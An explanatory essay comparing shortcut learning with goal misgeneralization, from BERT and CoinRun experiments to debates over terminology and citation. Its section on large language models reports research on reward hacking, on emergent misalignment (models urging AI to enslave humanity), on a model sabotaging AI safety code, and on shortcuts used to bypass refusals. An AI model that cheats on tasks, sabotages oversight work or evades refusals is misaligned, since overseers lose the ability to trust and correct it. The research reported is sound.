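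McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found shortcuts in language models that judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models only checked whether every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule correctly predicts that "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", but it also predicts, wrongly, that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors". In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it.

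McCoy and colleagues wrote 30,000 test pairs, half of which broke this rule or one of two narrower versions. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. On the pairs that broke the rules, it scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, and on those that swapped subject and object it scored 0%. Scores this far below chance show that BERT was consistently applying the wrong rule rather than guessing.

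### Which rules survive which tests

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues brought cases like these together in one framework. They noted that researchers had already studied the phenomenon under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

The simplest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the shapes appeared in other corners it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the locations. It could also have told the training pictures apart by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

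| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Shapes moved | Shapes resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorize each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Use the location | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Count white pixels | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Use the shape | Works | Works | Works | Works |

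Machine-learning researchers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. This test detects memorization, but the rules based on location, size and shape all pass it. An out-of-distribution test shifts the data's distribution, for example by moving the shapes. Shortcuts pass the ordinary test but fail an out-of-distribution test that the intended rule would pass. One out-of-distribution test may not be enough, since a network that counts pixels would still pass if the shapes were only moved.

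Whether a rule is a shortcut also depends on what people wanted, which the training pictures don't show. Someone who wanted a location detector would be happy with the star-and-moon network. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that such failures are "neither a failure to learn nor a failure to generalise at all". The network does carry its rule over to new cases, but not to the ones people had in mind.

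### Why training settles on one rule

When several rules fit the data, which one a network learns depends on its architecture, its training data, the loss function and the algorithm that adjusts its weights. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel position, so it could easily learn locations. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

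Cross-entropy, the usual loss function, puts little pressure on a network to find a better rule after it has found one that works. Examples the network already predicts well change it very little, as they do when a program fits scores to people's comparisons. Once the network can use the location to give the correct label a probability of 0.99, the push to improve is 50 times weaker than it was at 0.5, so further training does little to teach it the shape. Standard training algorithms also tend to find simple functions first.

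Geirhos and colleagues summarize this by saying that networks always learn the easiest solution. This explains little unless we can predict which solution is easiest for a given network. They acknowledge this, and say that strong claims about how training methods and architectures interact are possible only in simple cases.

### Equally good models that behave differently

Sometimes a network can get the best score only by using a misleading clue. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and the ink can reflect something the doctor knows that isn't visible in the photograph. A network trained on such photographs does better on the ordinary test if it uses the ink. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when several rules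 score equally well and the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. In it, each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D. If β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, the rate is 0.2 per day. If β is 1.2 and D is 1 day, the rate is also 0.2, so early case counts can't distinguish the two epidemics. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the second.

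D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted which copies would do best on corrupted ones.

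They also trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All had similar accuracy, but they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations to very different degrees. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

The random seed doesn't explain most of the failure on pixelated pictures, since every copy lost more than half its accuracy. But changing the seed explores only a few of the rules that fit the data, so these experiments probably underestimate the role of chance.

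### When the learner's own actions mislead it

When a program acts, it affects the data it sees next. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagined a network that learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's action well except at the start of each stop. On the road, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a network that follows this rule never starts braking. The network would drive better with the dashboard hidden, even though it would have less information.

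*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains the error as confounding. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, so the light is correlated with later braking even though it doesn't cause the braking.

The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. When they added the expert's previous action to the network's input, the network needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as it had without it, or never performed as well. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't seen, but scored lower when it played. Earlier driving experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* fit this pattern. A network that saw the car's past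 positions did better on recorded driving, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

A larger set of recordings may not help, because the misleading pattern is present in all of them. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then let the network act with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On the control tasks, this identified the correct inputs in tens of trials, but they tested it only in artificial settings. The method also requires a reward or an expert who can answer questions.

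*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known instance has needed its own fix, unless an expert can keep correcting the policy, which is expensive. It calls this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning". It also cites a dissenting view that a policy fails because its own actions lead it into situations missing from the recordings, not because of causal confusion.

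Reward models can make the same kind of mistake. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which programs that learned a reward from people's preferences linked the reward to the wrong causes, even with many comparisons. A reward model for RLHF could therefore learn a shortcut before reinforcement learning begins.

### Overfitting in games and the original CoinRun

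Until the late 2010s, researchers usually tested reinforcement learning agents on the same games or levels they had trained on, so an agent could score well by memorizing them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes several studies from that year that used separate environments for training and testing. In one, agents memorized particular mazes, and common precautions such as random starting positions often failed to prevent it. In another, agents' performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on the program that had generated their training levels.

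Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, including John Schulman, built the game CoinRun to measure this problem. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want, so they can keep the test levels separate from the training levels.

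"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" describes agents that trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels of the video game CoinRun and were then tested on new levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents did best when almost every attempt took place on a new level, which exposed them to about 2 million levels. With only 500 training levels, larger networks and standard methods against overfitting helped, but adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of those methods.

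The training and test levels came from the same generator, so in Geirhos's framework this was an ordinary test. It could expose an agent that had memorized levels, but it couldn't distinguish an agent that had learned to run right from one that had learned to reach the coin. Cobbe's team also built a harder version with coins scattered across platforms, but they trained agents on it from the start, so it didn't separate the two rules either. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later separated them by moving the coin.

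### How well the remedies worked

The simplest remedy is to change the training data so that the shortcut stops working. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in their test, equal to about 8% of the original training set, and BERT then did very well on the test. The improvement partly carried over to kinds of sentences they had left out. But BERT scored 0% on pairs in which a passive first sentence implied the second, probably because it had seen many similar pairs in which it didn't. Equalizing pneumonia rates removed the gap between hospitals in Zech's experiment, but both teams had to know which shortcut to block.

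*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed combining a general animal detector with a small set of labeled wildlife-camera pictures from each new region. The method assumes that a classifier won't transfer to a new region on its own. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 wildlife pictures to test whether classifiers work in new regions.

Other researchers tried to make the training procedure resist shortcuts. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), Khosla, Zhou and colleagues explicitly modeled the bias of each dataset, which helped when they combined datasets. In 2019 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues gave more weight to whichever group of examples a network was handling worst, such as water birds photographed on land. This often failed on its own, because a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no group with a high loss.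 When they also limited how closely the network could fit the training data, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Later work got similar results with less computation. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2022 that training on equal numbers of examples from each group worked about as well as more complicated methods. The same year, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining only a network's last layer on a small balanced set was often enough. The earlier layers had already learned to recognize the birds, but the last layer relied too much on the background. These methods still require someone to identify the groups, at least in a small set of examples.

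Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimization in 2019 to find the reliable clues without anyone having to specify them. The method compares training sets collected under different conditions and looks for features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits that a network had to sort into low and high. They gave a quarter of the digits the wrong label, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. They also colored the digits so that color matched the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test.

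"Invariant Risk Minimization" (2019) describes an experiment in classifying colored images of handwritten digits. Color predicted the label better than shape did in both training sets, but its link to the label was reversed in the test set. Ordinary training relied on color and scored about 17% on the test, while the paper's new method scored about 67%. The new method could reject color because color's reliability changed between the training sets, while shape's stayed at 75%.

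Invariant risk minimization did much worse on realistic data. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the method's four inventors, compared it and other methods with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven datasets, including Beery's wildlife pictures. None beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that even in a simple linear model, invariant risk minimization can need more training sets than there are misleading features.

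A larger model trained on more data sometimes helped more than these special methods. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger network that had first trained on 300 million pictures. Its accuracy on the pixelated pictures averaged 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network. But copies with different seeds still varied much more on corrupted pictures than on ordinary ones.

### Shortcuts in large language models

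Researchers still find shortcuts in large language models, which train on far more text than BERT did. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Chantal Shaib and colleagues found that models associate grammatical patterns with topics. A model that has seen many geography questions built like "Where is Paris located?" may still answer "France" when most of the words are replaced with nonsense that keeps the same grammatical pattern. The researchers found this in open models and GPT-4o, and used such patterns to bypass the models' refusals of harmful requests.

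Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and by 38 for Llama 3.3. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new option is harder to choose, not because the models relied on a shortcut. Companies have since replaced most of the models in both experiments, so the results may not apply to current models.

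Related evidence comes from robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that these models are largely insensitive to changes in the instruction. One proposed explanation is that the detailed images outweigh the short text. If a scene was always paired with the same task in training, a robot that ignores its instructions could still do that task well, even when asked for a different one.

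## Does goal misgeneralization name anything that shortcut learning did not?

Alignment researchers instead came to the problem by asking whether a trained network could have its own objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) called a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that examines possible moves does this by design. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might unintentionally produce a network that runs such a search, and they called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective would be whatever happened to work in training and might differ from what the developers wanted.

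Hubinger and colleagues expected networks that run their own search mainly where tasks vary a lot. In their toy model, training can put a total effort P into N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Building a search of strength *x* into the network takes f(*x*) of that effort and helps in every situation. The rest is divided among the situations, because tuning for one doesn't help in the others, so each one gets (P − f(*x*))/N + *x*. If P is 100 and f(*x*) is *x*², the best value of *x* is 0.5 with one situation and 5 with ten. They offered this only as a toy model, and wrote that the systems of the time certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

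Their example of how an objective could go wrong doesn't depend on search. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it is rewarded for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In new mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate reliably to the red objects, so that "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". Geirhos's network for telling stars from moons, described the following year, had the same problem, because two rules fitted its training data and only a test on different data could show which one it had learned.

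This kind of failure had several names before "goal misgeneralization" became the usual term. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues described a "reward-result gap" between the reward a system was trained on and the one it appears to pursue. In 2019 Vladimir Mikulik distinguished systems that lose their abilities under distribution shift from systems that keep them but use them for a different purpose. Hubinger then called the second problem a failure of objective robustness.

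Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to produce such failures in real agents. Under their definition, an agent trained on a reward R fails in this way if it scores poorly after its surroundings change, not because it has lost its skills but because it now uses them as if it were pursuing some other goal, R′. The agent need not contain a search or represent R′ anywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the version published at the conference ICML, kept the idea but adopted a name suggested by Rohin Shah of DeepMind. The change was meant to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, a mistake in the reward itself.

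### What happened when the coin moved

The experiments used altered versions of simple video games. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, except when the team was varying the training levels.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, often missing the coin |
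| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a gem | Yellow gem in a random place | Yellow star and red gem | Almost always went to the yellow star |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last game, the agent gets a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key is a good policy when keys are scarce. In the test levels, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to get them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

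In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the CoinRun experiment to demonstrate a method sold by their company, Aligned AI. On 50,000 test levels, the ordinary agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its path. They thought the agent's lead could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the score alone isn't enough to tell what the agent had learned to pursue. Its behavior is better evidence. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

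An example helps explain why average reward is a poor guide during training. Suppose the coin is worth 1 point and moves in 2% of the training levels, and an agent that runs right misses it in half of those. Its average reward is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.99. An agent that always gets the coin averages 1.00, so a developer watching the average could easily overlook the difference of 0.01.

Even so, moving the coin in a few levels changed what agents learned. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. Moving it in 2% cut the frequency of the failure to about a third, as a reader noted in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a blog post about the preprint. One reason may be that the agents trained for 200 million steps. A level ends after at most 1,000 steps, so they made at least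 200,000 attempts, about 4,000 of them with a moved coin. The same reader noticed that agents also died or got stuck more often as the coin was moved in more levels, and guessed that they had learned to do something more complicated than run right but weren't yet good at it.

Developers can also replace random training levels with ones chosen by a second program, which looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that runs right loses 0.01 points on average but a full point on any level where it misses the coin, so the program will keep choosing such levels until the agent learns to go to the coin.

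### Two wrong goals in one agent

The training algorithm uses two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor chooses the next action. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and its estimates are used during training to determine which actions to make more likely. Once training ends, the critic has no effect on what the agent does.

Koch and colleagues later revised their preprint to compare the actor and the critic more closely. In 950 images from CoinRun levels, the critic's value estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. The team then changed the final wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, but the actor continued through the wall in all 114 trials. The critic had learned to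 value reaching the wall, the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

After jbkjr and Langosco's post presented an early form of this analysis, Jacob Hilton, who had studied a CoinRun agent's network in detail, pointed out a complication. The agent had trained on the original game, but the test levels came from a slightly different later version, so the test was further from the training data than the team had realized.

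### A wider definition and five more examples

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system. It counted a system as capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it has the abilities the intended goal requires but its behavior fits some other goal that also worked in training.

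One of their agents had to visit colored spheres in an order it had not been told. During training it shared its simulated world with a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that used the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points. In another example, an agent picked up shields as protection from monsters, and in games longer than its training games, it kept collecting them after the monsters were gone.

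A third agent continued to learn while it worked, so it had no separate training period. It learned to chop trees as fast as possible and cut them all down, although slower chopping would have earned more in the long run. It recovered only because the trees eventually grew back. One reader considered this a fairly mild failure of ability, since the agent corrected its mistake.

The other two examples involved language models. DeepMind's Gopher was given sample exchanges in which it had to request the values of unknown quantities before doing a sum. When a new sum had no unknowns, it still generated a needless question. OpenAI's InstructGPT, trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store.

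The InstructGPT case is hard to classify. Its labelers had been told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rated the robbery advice highly, in which case the reward was flawed. The DeepMind team reports in *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post published with the paper, that it asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that some labelers would have rated such answers highly and others would not. The classification depends on how labelers would have rated a polite refusal, which nobody recorded.

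The post also describes failed attempts to find examples. The team had thought that a language model used to summarizing news might invent facts when given essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behavior was generally odd rather than a competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The spheres and InstructGPT examples appeared without any effort to provoke them.

### The case that it is a new name for shortcuts

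The wider definition is the easiest to criticize as relabeling. It also covers image classifiers, such as one that mistakes a husky for a wolf because of snow in the picture. If a classifier's "goal" can be whatever rule it has learned, nearly every shortcut is a case of goal misgeneralization, and the two terms are interchangeable.

The narrower definition also describes a failure with familiar causes. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "a type of out-of-distribution robustness failure". They say it arises because several possible rewards fit the training levels equally well and the training procedure happens to favor the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues had called this underspecification in 2020.

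The remedies are also familiar from shortcut learning. Moving a few coins in training is the same idea as adding sentence pairs that break BERT's word-overlap rule. Armstrong and colleagues had their program examine images from the new levels, without any rewards, and produce two candidate goals. A person chose between two pictures, one for each goal. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent that pursued both goals at once, with no human choice, got it 65.42% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues describe their approach as related to earlier methods that train several image classifiers to rely on different features and then choose among them.

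The best experimental evidence for relabeling comes from *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), which studied the maze where the agent had to choose between a familiar color and a familiar shape. In the released code, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It preferred the gem, apparently because it had learned to go to the yellow thing.

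Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found some accidental causes. The program shrank each image before the agent received it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Each training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours. The trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement.

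A computer stores a color image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the green grid. A yellow gem also shows up in that grid, but a pure red line on a black background doesn't, so an agent that uses only the green grid goes to the gem. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem, which suggests that different agents had learned to use different grids.

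Which grid an agent used depended largely on the random seed, a source of variation that D'Amour and colleagues had studied in image classifiers. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference for a green line over a red one explained only 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may have mattered to it too. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, although it was highly capable.

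Most of the maze agents had learned a detector that worked in training, as shortcut learning would predict. They hadn't really learned a goal about yellow things, but they were still good at navigating. The shortcut explains why an agent chose one object over another, while the term "goal misgeneralization" draws attention to how the agent then uses its intact abilities to act on that choice.

### Was the 2021 demonstration the first?

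The 2021 preprint and the 2022 paper both say they provide the first explicit empirical demonstrations of this failure. The closest earlier experiments on systems that act were on causal confusion. In de Haan's 2019 experiments, a network that copied an expert's play did worse when it could see the expert's previous action. Its score dropped because it played badly, and nobody showed that it was skillfully pursuing something else. The imagined car that never starts to brake is a closer match, since it might steer perfectly well, but "do whatever you just did" is hard to describe as a goal. These networks also learned by imitation, so they had no training reward to stop pursuing.

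The claim therefore seems to hold for reinforcement learning, as the paper's discussion section words it, but not under Shah's wider definition. If a classifier can have a goal, BERT was already misgeneralizing one in 2019 when it consistently applied its word-overlap rule, and so were many of the systems in Geirhos's review.

No peer reviews of the ICML paper appear to be public, so we can't tell whether referees questioned the word "first". Reactions to the blog post came mostly from people who already accepted the idea. Shah wrote that he was glad "these experiments have finally been run". jbkjr and Langosco had expected this. They acknowledged that the problem might already seem obvious to alignment researchers, but hoped to persuade researchers who study distribution shift that it was real.

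### What the distinction adds

Researchers studying shortcuts had mostly measured how far a system's score fell. From that alone, a developer can't tell whether the system has become helpless or is now doing the wrong thing well. Koch and colleagues argued that this difference matters because an incompetent system can cause an accident, as when a self-driving car fails to brake, while a capable agent with the wrong objective can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Such an agent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

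The agent that followed the wrong partner shows this on a small scale. It lost points because it was still good at following. If it had lost its ability to move, it would have visited no spheres and lost no points. In the X-ray and wildlife examples, the natural worry is instead that a classifier is less accurate than its developers believe, and making it more accurate in new conditions solves the problem.

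The claim that other failures have limited consequences is weaker, because an incompetent program in charge of a power grid could do enormous damage. It is more defensible to say that more skill usually reduces the damage from incompetence but can increase the damage from a wrong goal. None of the game experiments tested this prediction by comparing agents of different ability, so it is supported mainly by argument.

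Greater capability could also make the failure less likely. Koch and colleagues suggested that if the true reward is hard to predict, a larger network may be able to learn it where a smaller one would learn only a proxy. More capable systems would then misgeneralize less often, but the results would be worse when they did.

The narrower definition thus covers only shortcuts learned by an agent that keeps its abilities and appears to use them for a different purpose. These shortcuts pose a different danger, but there is much less evidence that they need a different remedy, since varied training data helps with both these and other shortcuts.

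### When does a system have a goal?

All of this depends on telling a wrong goal from a lack of ability, which behavior alone doesn't settle. Someone who loses at chess may be playing badly or losing on purpose. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that observed behavior can't determine both an agent's preferences and how rationally it pursues them, even with a bias toward simple explanations. Hubinger and colleagues noted the extreme case, in which even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

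Defenders reply that researchers usually have more information than behavior alone. A researcher can prompt a model differently or train it a little further, and see whether the missing ability appears. Koch and colleagues, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treat a system as having a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does.

The revised preprint also includes a numerical test that compares two explanations of a recorded path through a grid. In one, an "agent" heads for some square and occasionally moves at random. In the other, a "device" follows a fixed table that gives an action for each thing in front of it. The test uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the path came from an agent. For paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, the agent explanation was about eight million times as likely as the device explanation. For paths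 that wandered because the starting point had moved, the probability of an agent was only 7%. But these were easy cases, because scripts had generated the paths to imitate each kind of failure. The team acknowledged that the test quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and that it is generally hard to decide in advance how likely each possible goal is.

Agents trained in less tidy conditions may not have a single goal. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice between goals was often "inexplicable". Dorn et al. suspected that small features of the environment determined which goal an agent pursued. The behavior of the agent in the game of keys and chests could also be described as either "collect keys and sometimes open chests" or "collect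 all the keys, then open the chests".

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organization, objected to the term "goal misgeneralization", arguing that it confuses two problems. In the first, an AI trained to make people happy learns a concept of happiness that matches its developers' concept in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones, and it ends up keeping people permanently drugged. In the second, the AI never pursues happiness at all, but has a mixture of other goals that happened to produce happy people during training. Soares thought "misgeneralization" was misleading for both problems, especially the second. Humans who invented contraception, for example, weren't misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because they had not evolved to have one.

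He worried that the confusion would make the problem look too easy. Understanding a concept doesn't make a system pursue it, but readers might conclude that the problem will solve itself because a smarter AI will probably understand what people mean by happiness.

Langosco or one of his coauthors replied, quoting "our definition", that only the second problem is goal misgeneralization. In the first, the AI would still get a high reward, so the fault lies in the reward. He also conceded that the definition has flaws, such as assuming that a reward designed for the training environment has a clear meaning outside it, but he knew of none without similarly large problems.

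Another reader objected that "misgeneralization" implies there is one natural way to generalize correctly, and tentatively proposed "malgeneralization" instead. Someone replied that programmers routinely say their software did the wrong thing, meaning it didn't do what they had in mind. Geirhos and colleagues had made much the same point in 2020, when they wrote that networks that learn shortcuts do generalize, but not in the way people intended. The two vocabularies have the same difficulty here.

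### Evidence from large language models

Experiments from 2025 are a better test of whether it helps to describe a system by its goals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In some answers, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports malicious answers in up to half of cases.

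In the most informative comparison, the code was similarly insecure, but the user asked for the flaws for a computer security class. Training on these examples had almost no effect on the model's other answers. If the model had learned only a rule about what code to write, the two versions should have had similar effects. The difference makes sense if training also changed something closer to a purpose or a character, which then carried over to the model's other answers.

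Loss of ability doesn't explain the result well either. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect also appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters, so it doesn't require an especially capable system.

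These experiments fit the definition of goal misgeneralization only loosely, because the examples themselves were bad. The same applies to *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat because the reward was faulty, but it also began to misbehave in situations where it had never been rewarded for misbehaving. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

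Changing one line in the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehavior by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. The reward stayed the same, so the new instruction worked by changing what the cheating implied about the model's aims. No similar change would help a network that identifies cows by looking for grass. Research on shortcuts does include a loosely similar method, though. In 2019 Christopher Clark and colleagues trained a language model alongside a second model that already used a known shortcut, so that the main model would gain less from learning it.

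## Did the alignment papers acknowledge their predecessors?

The researchers who popularized RLHF and sparse autoencoders acknowledged that the underlying methods were not new. In the introduction to their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had already considered learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimizing it. They listed ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from ratings or rankings, starting with work by Akrour's team in 2011. They said their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's programs of 2012 and 2014, and their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" Wilson's. They described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and teaching much more complex behavior.

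That is a fair account of what Christiano's team added. The gaps in their survey of earlier work are mostly outside robotics and games. They don't mention the neural network that Chris Burges and colleagues fitted to comparisons of web pages in 2005, or the Heidelberg group's experiments with translation, which were the closest work on language at the time. Neither was the source of the algorithm, and the team credited Bradley and Terry for the formula.

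Anthropic put dictionary learning in the title of its 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues wrote that finding more sparse features than neurons is "mathematically identical to the classic problem of dictionary learning". They cited word-vector studies by Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian and Zhang, and Yun's work on BERT. For older research on sparse coding, they referred readers to the literature review in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They also thanked Bruno Olshausen for detailed comments.

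They were also generous to their competitors. They credited Conjecture's team for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options. They even credited Conjecture with identifying a large set of features in a language model, although Conjecture had called its own results on that model unclear.

### Gaps in the papers on goals

The papers behind goal misgeneralization cite their predecessors less consistently. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues discussed meta-learning, in which researchers train a network that can itself learn new tasks, and inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that many reward functions can explain the same behavior, and this problem is a predecessor of the maze example with the red doors. Hubinger's team expected any solution to their problem to resemble the solutions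 to the older one.

For distribution shift, however, they relied on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by fellow alignment researchers. None of their 35 references is about dataset bias, although Torralba and Efros had measured it eight years earlier. Beery's study of wildlife pictures and Zech's study of X-rays had also been published the year before. Eight of the references are blog posts or web pages by alignment researchers.

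Koch and colleagues acknowledged their predecessors better in their 2021 preprint. They cited Beery's study and invariant risk minimization, and explained that models often fail in new conditions because they have learned spurious correlations. They also credited two AI Alignment Forum posts with the ideas for the cheese maze and the game of keys and chests. But they didn't cite Geirhos's review of shortcut learning, D'Amour's paper on underspecification, or Torralba and Efros until a later revision. There they also added the original paper on the collection of games they had adapted, for which the preprint had cited only a report on a later competition.

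Koch's team never added a citation to the 2019 paper on causal confusion by de Haan and colleagues. De Haan's team had studied imitation learning, but warned that other machine-learning systems could have the same problem if their outputs affect their later inputs. This omission matters more than most because Koch's team claimed to be first, and discussing causal confusion would have required them to explain how their agents differed from de Haan's.

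In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah and colleagues called goal misgeneralization a subproblem of robustness and cited D'Amour. In an appendix, they wrote that image classifiers that rely on misleading clues, such as Zech's X-ray network, can be viewed as cases of it. That is true under their definition, but it reverses the history by fitting a classifier from 2018 to a term from 2022. They did not tell readers that Geirhos and colleagues had already gathered similar failures under the name "shortcut learning" in 2020.

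| Paper | Earlier work it credits | Relevant work it doesn't discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Akrour, Wilson, Knox and Stone, Fürnkranz | Burges on ranking; the Heidelberg group on translation |
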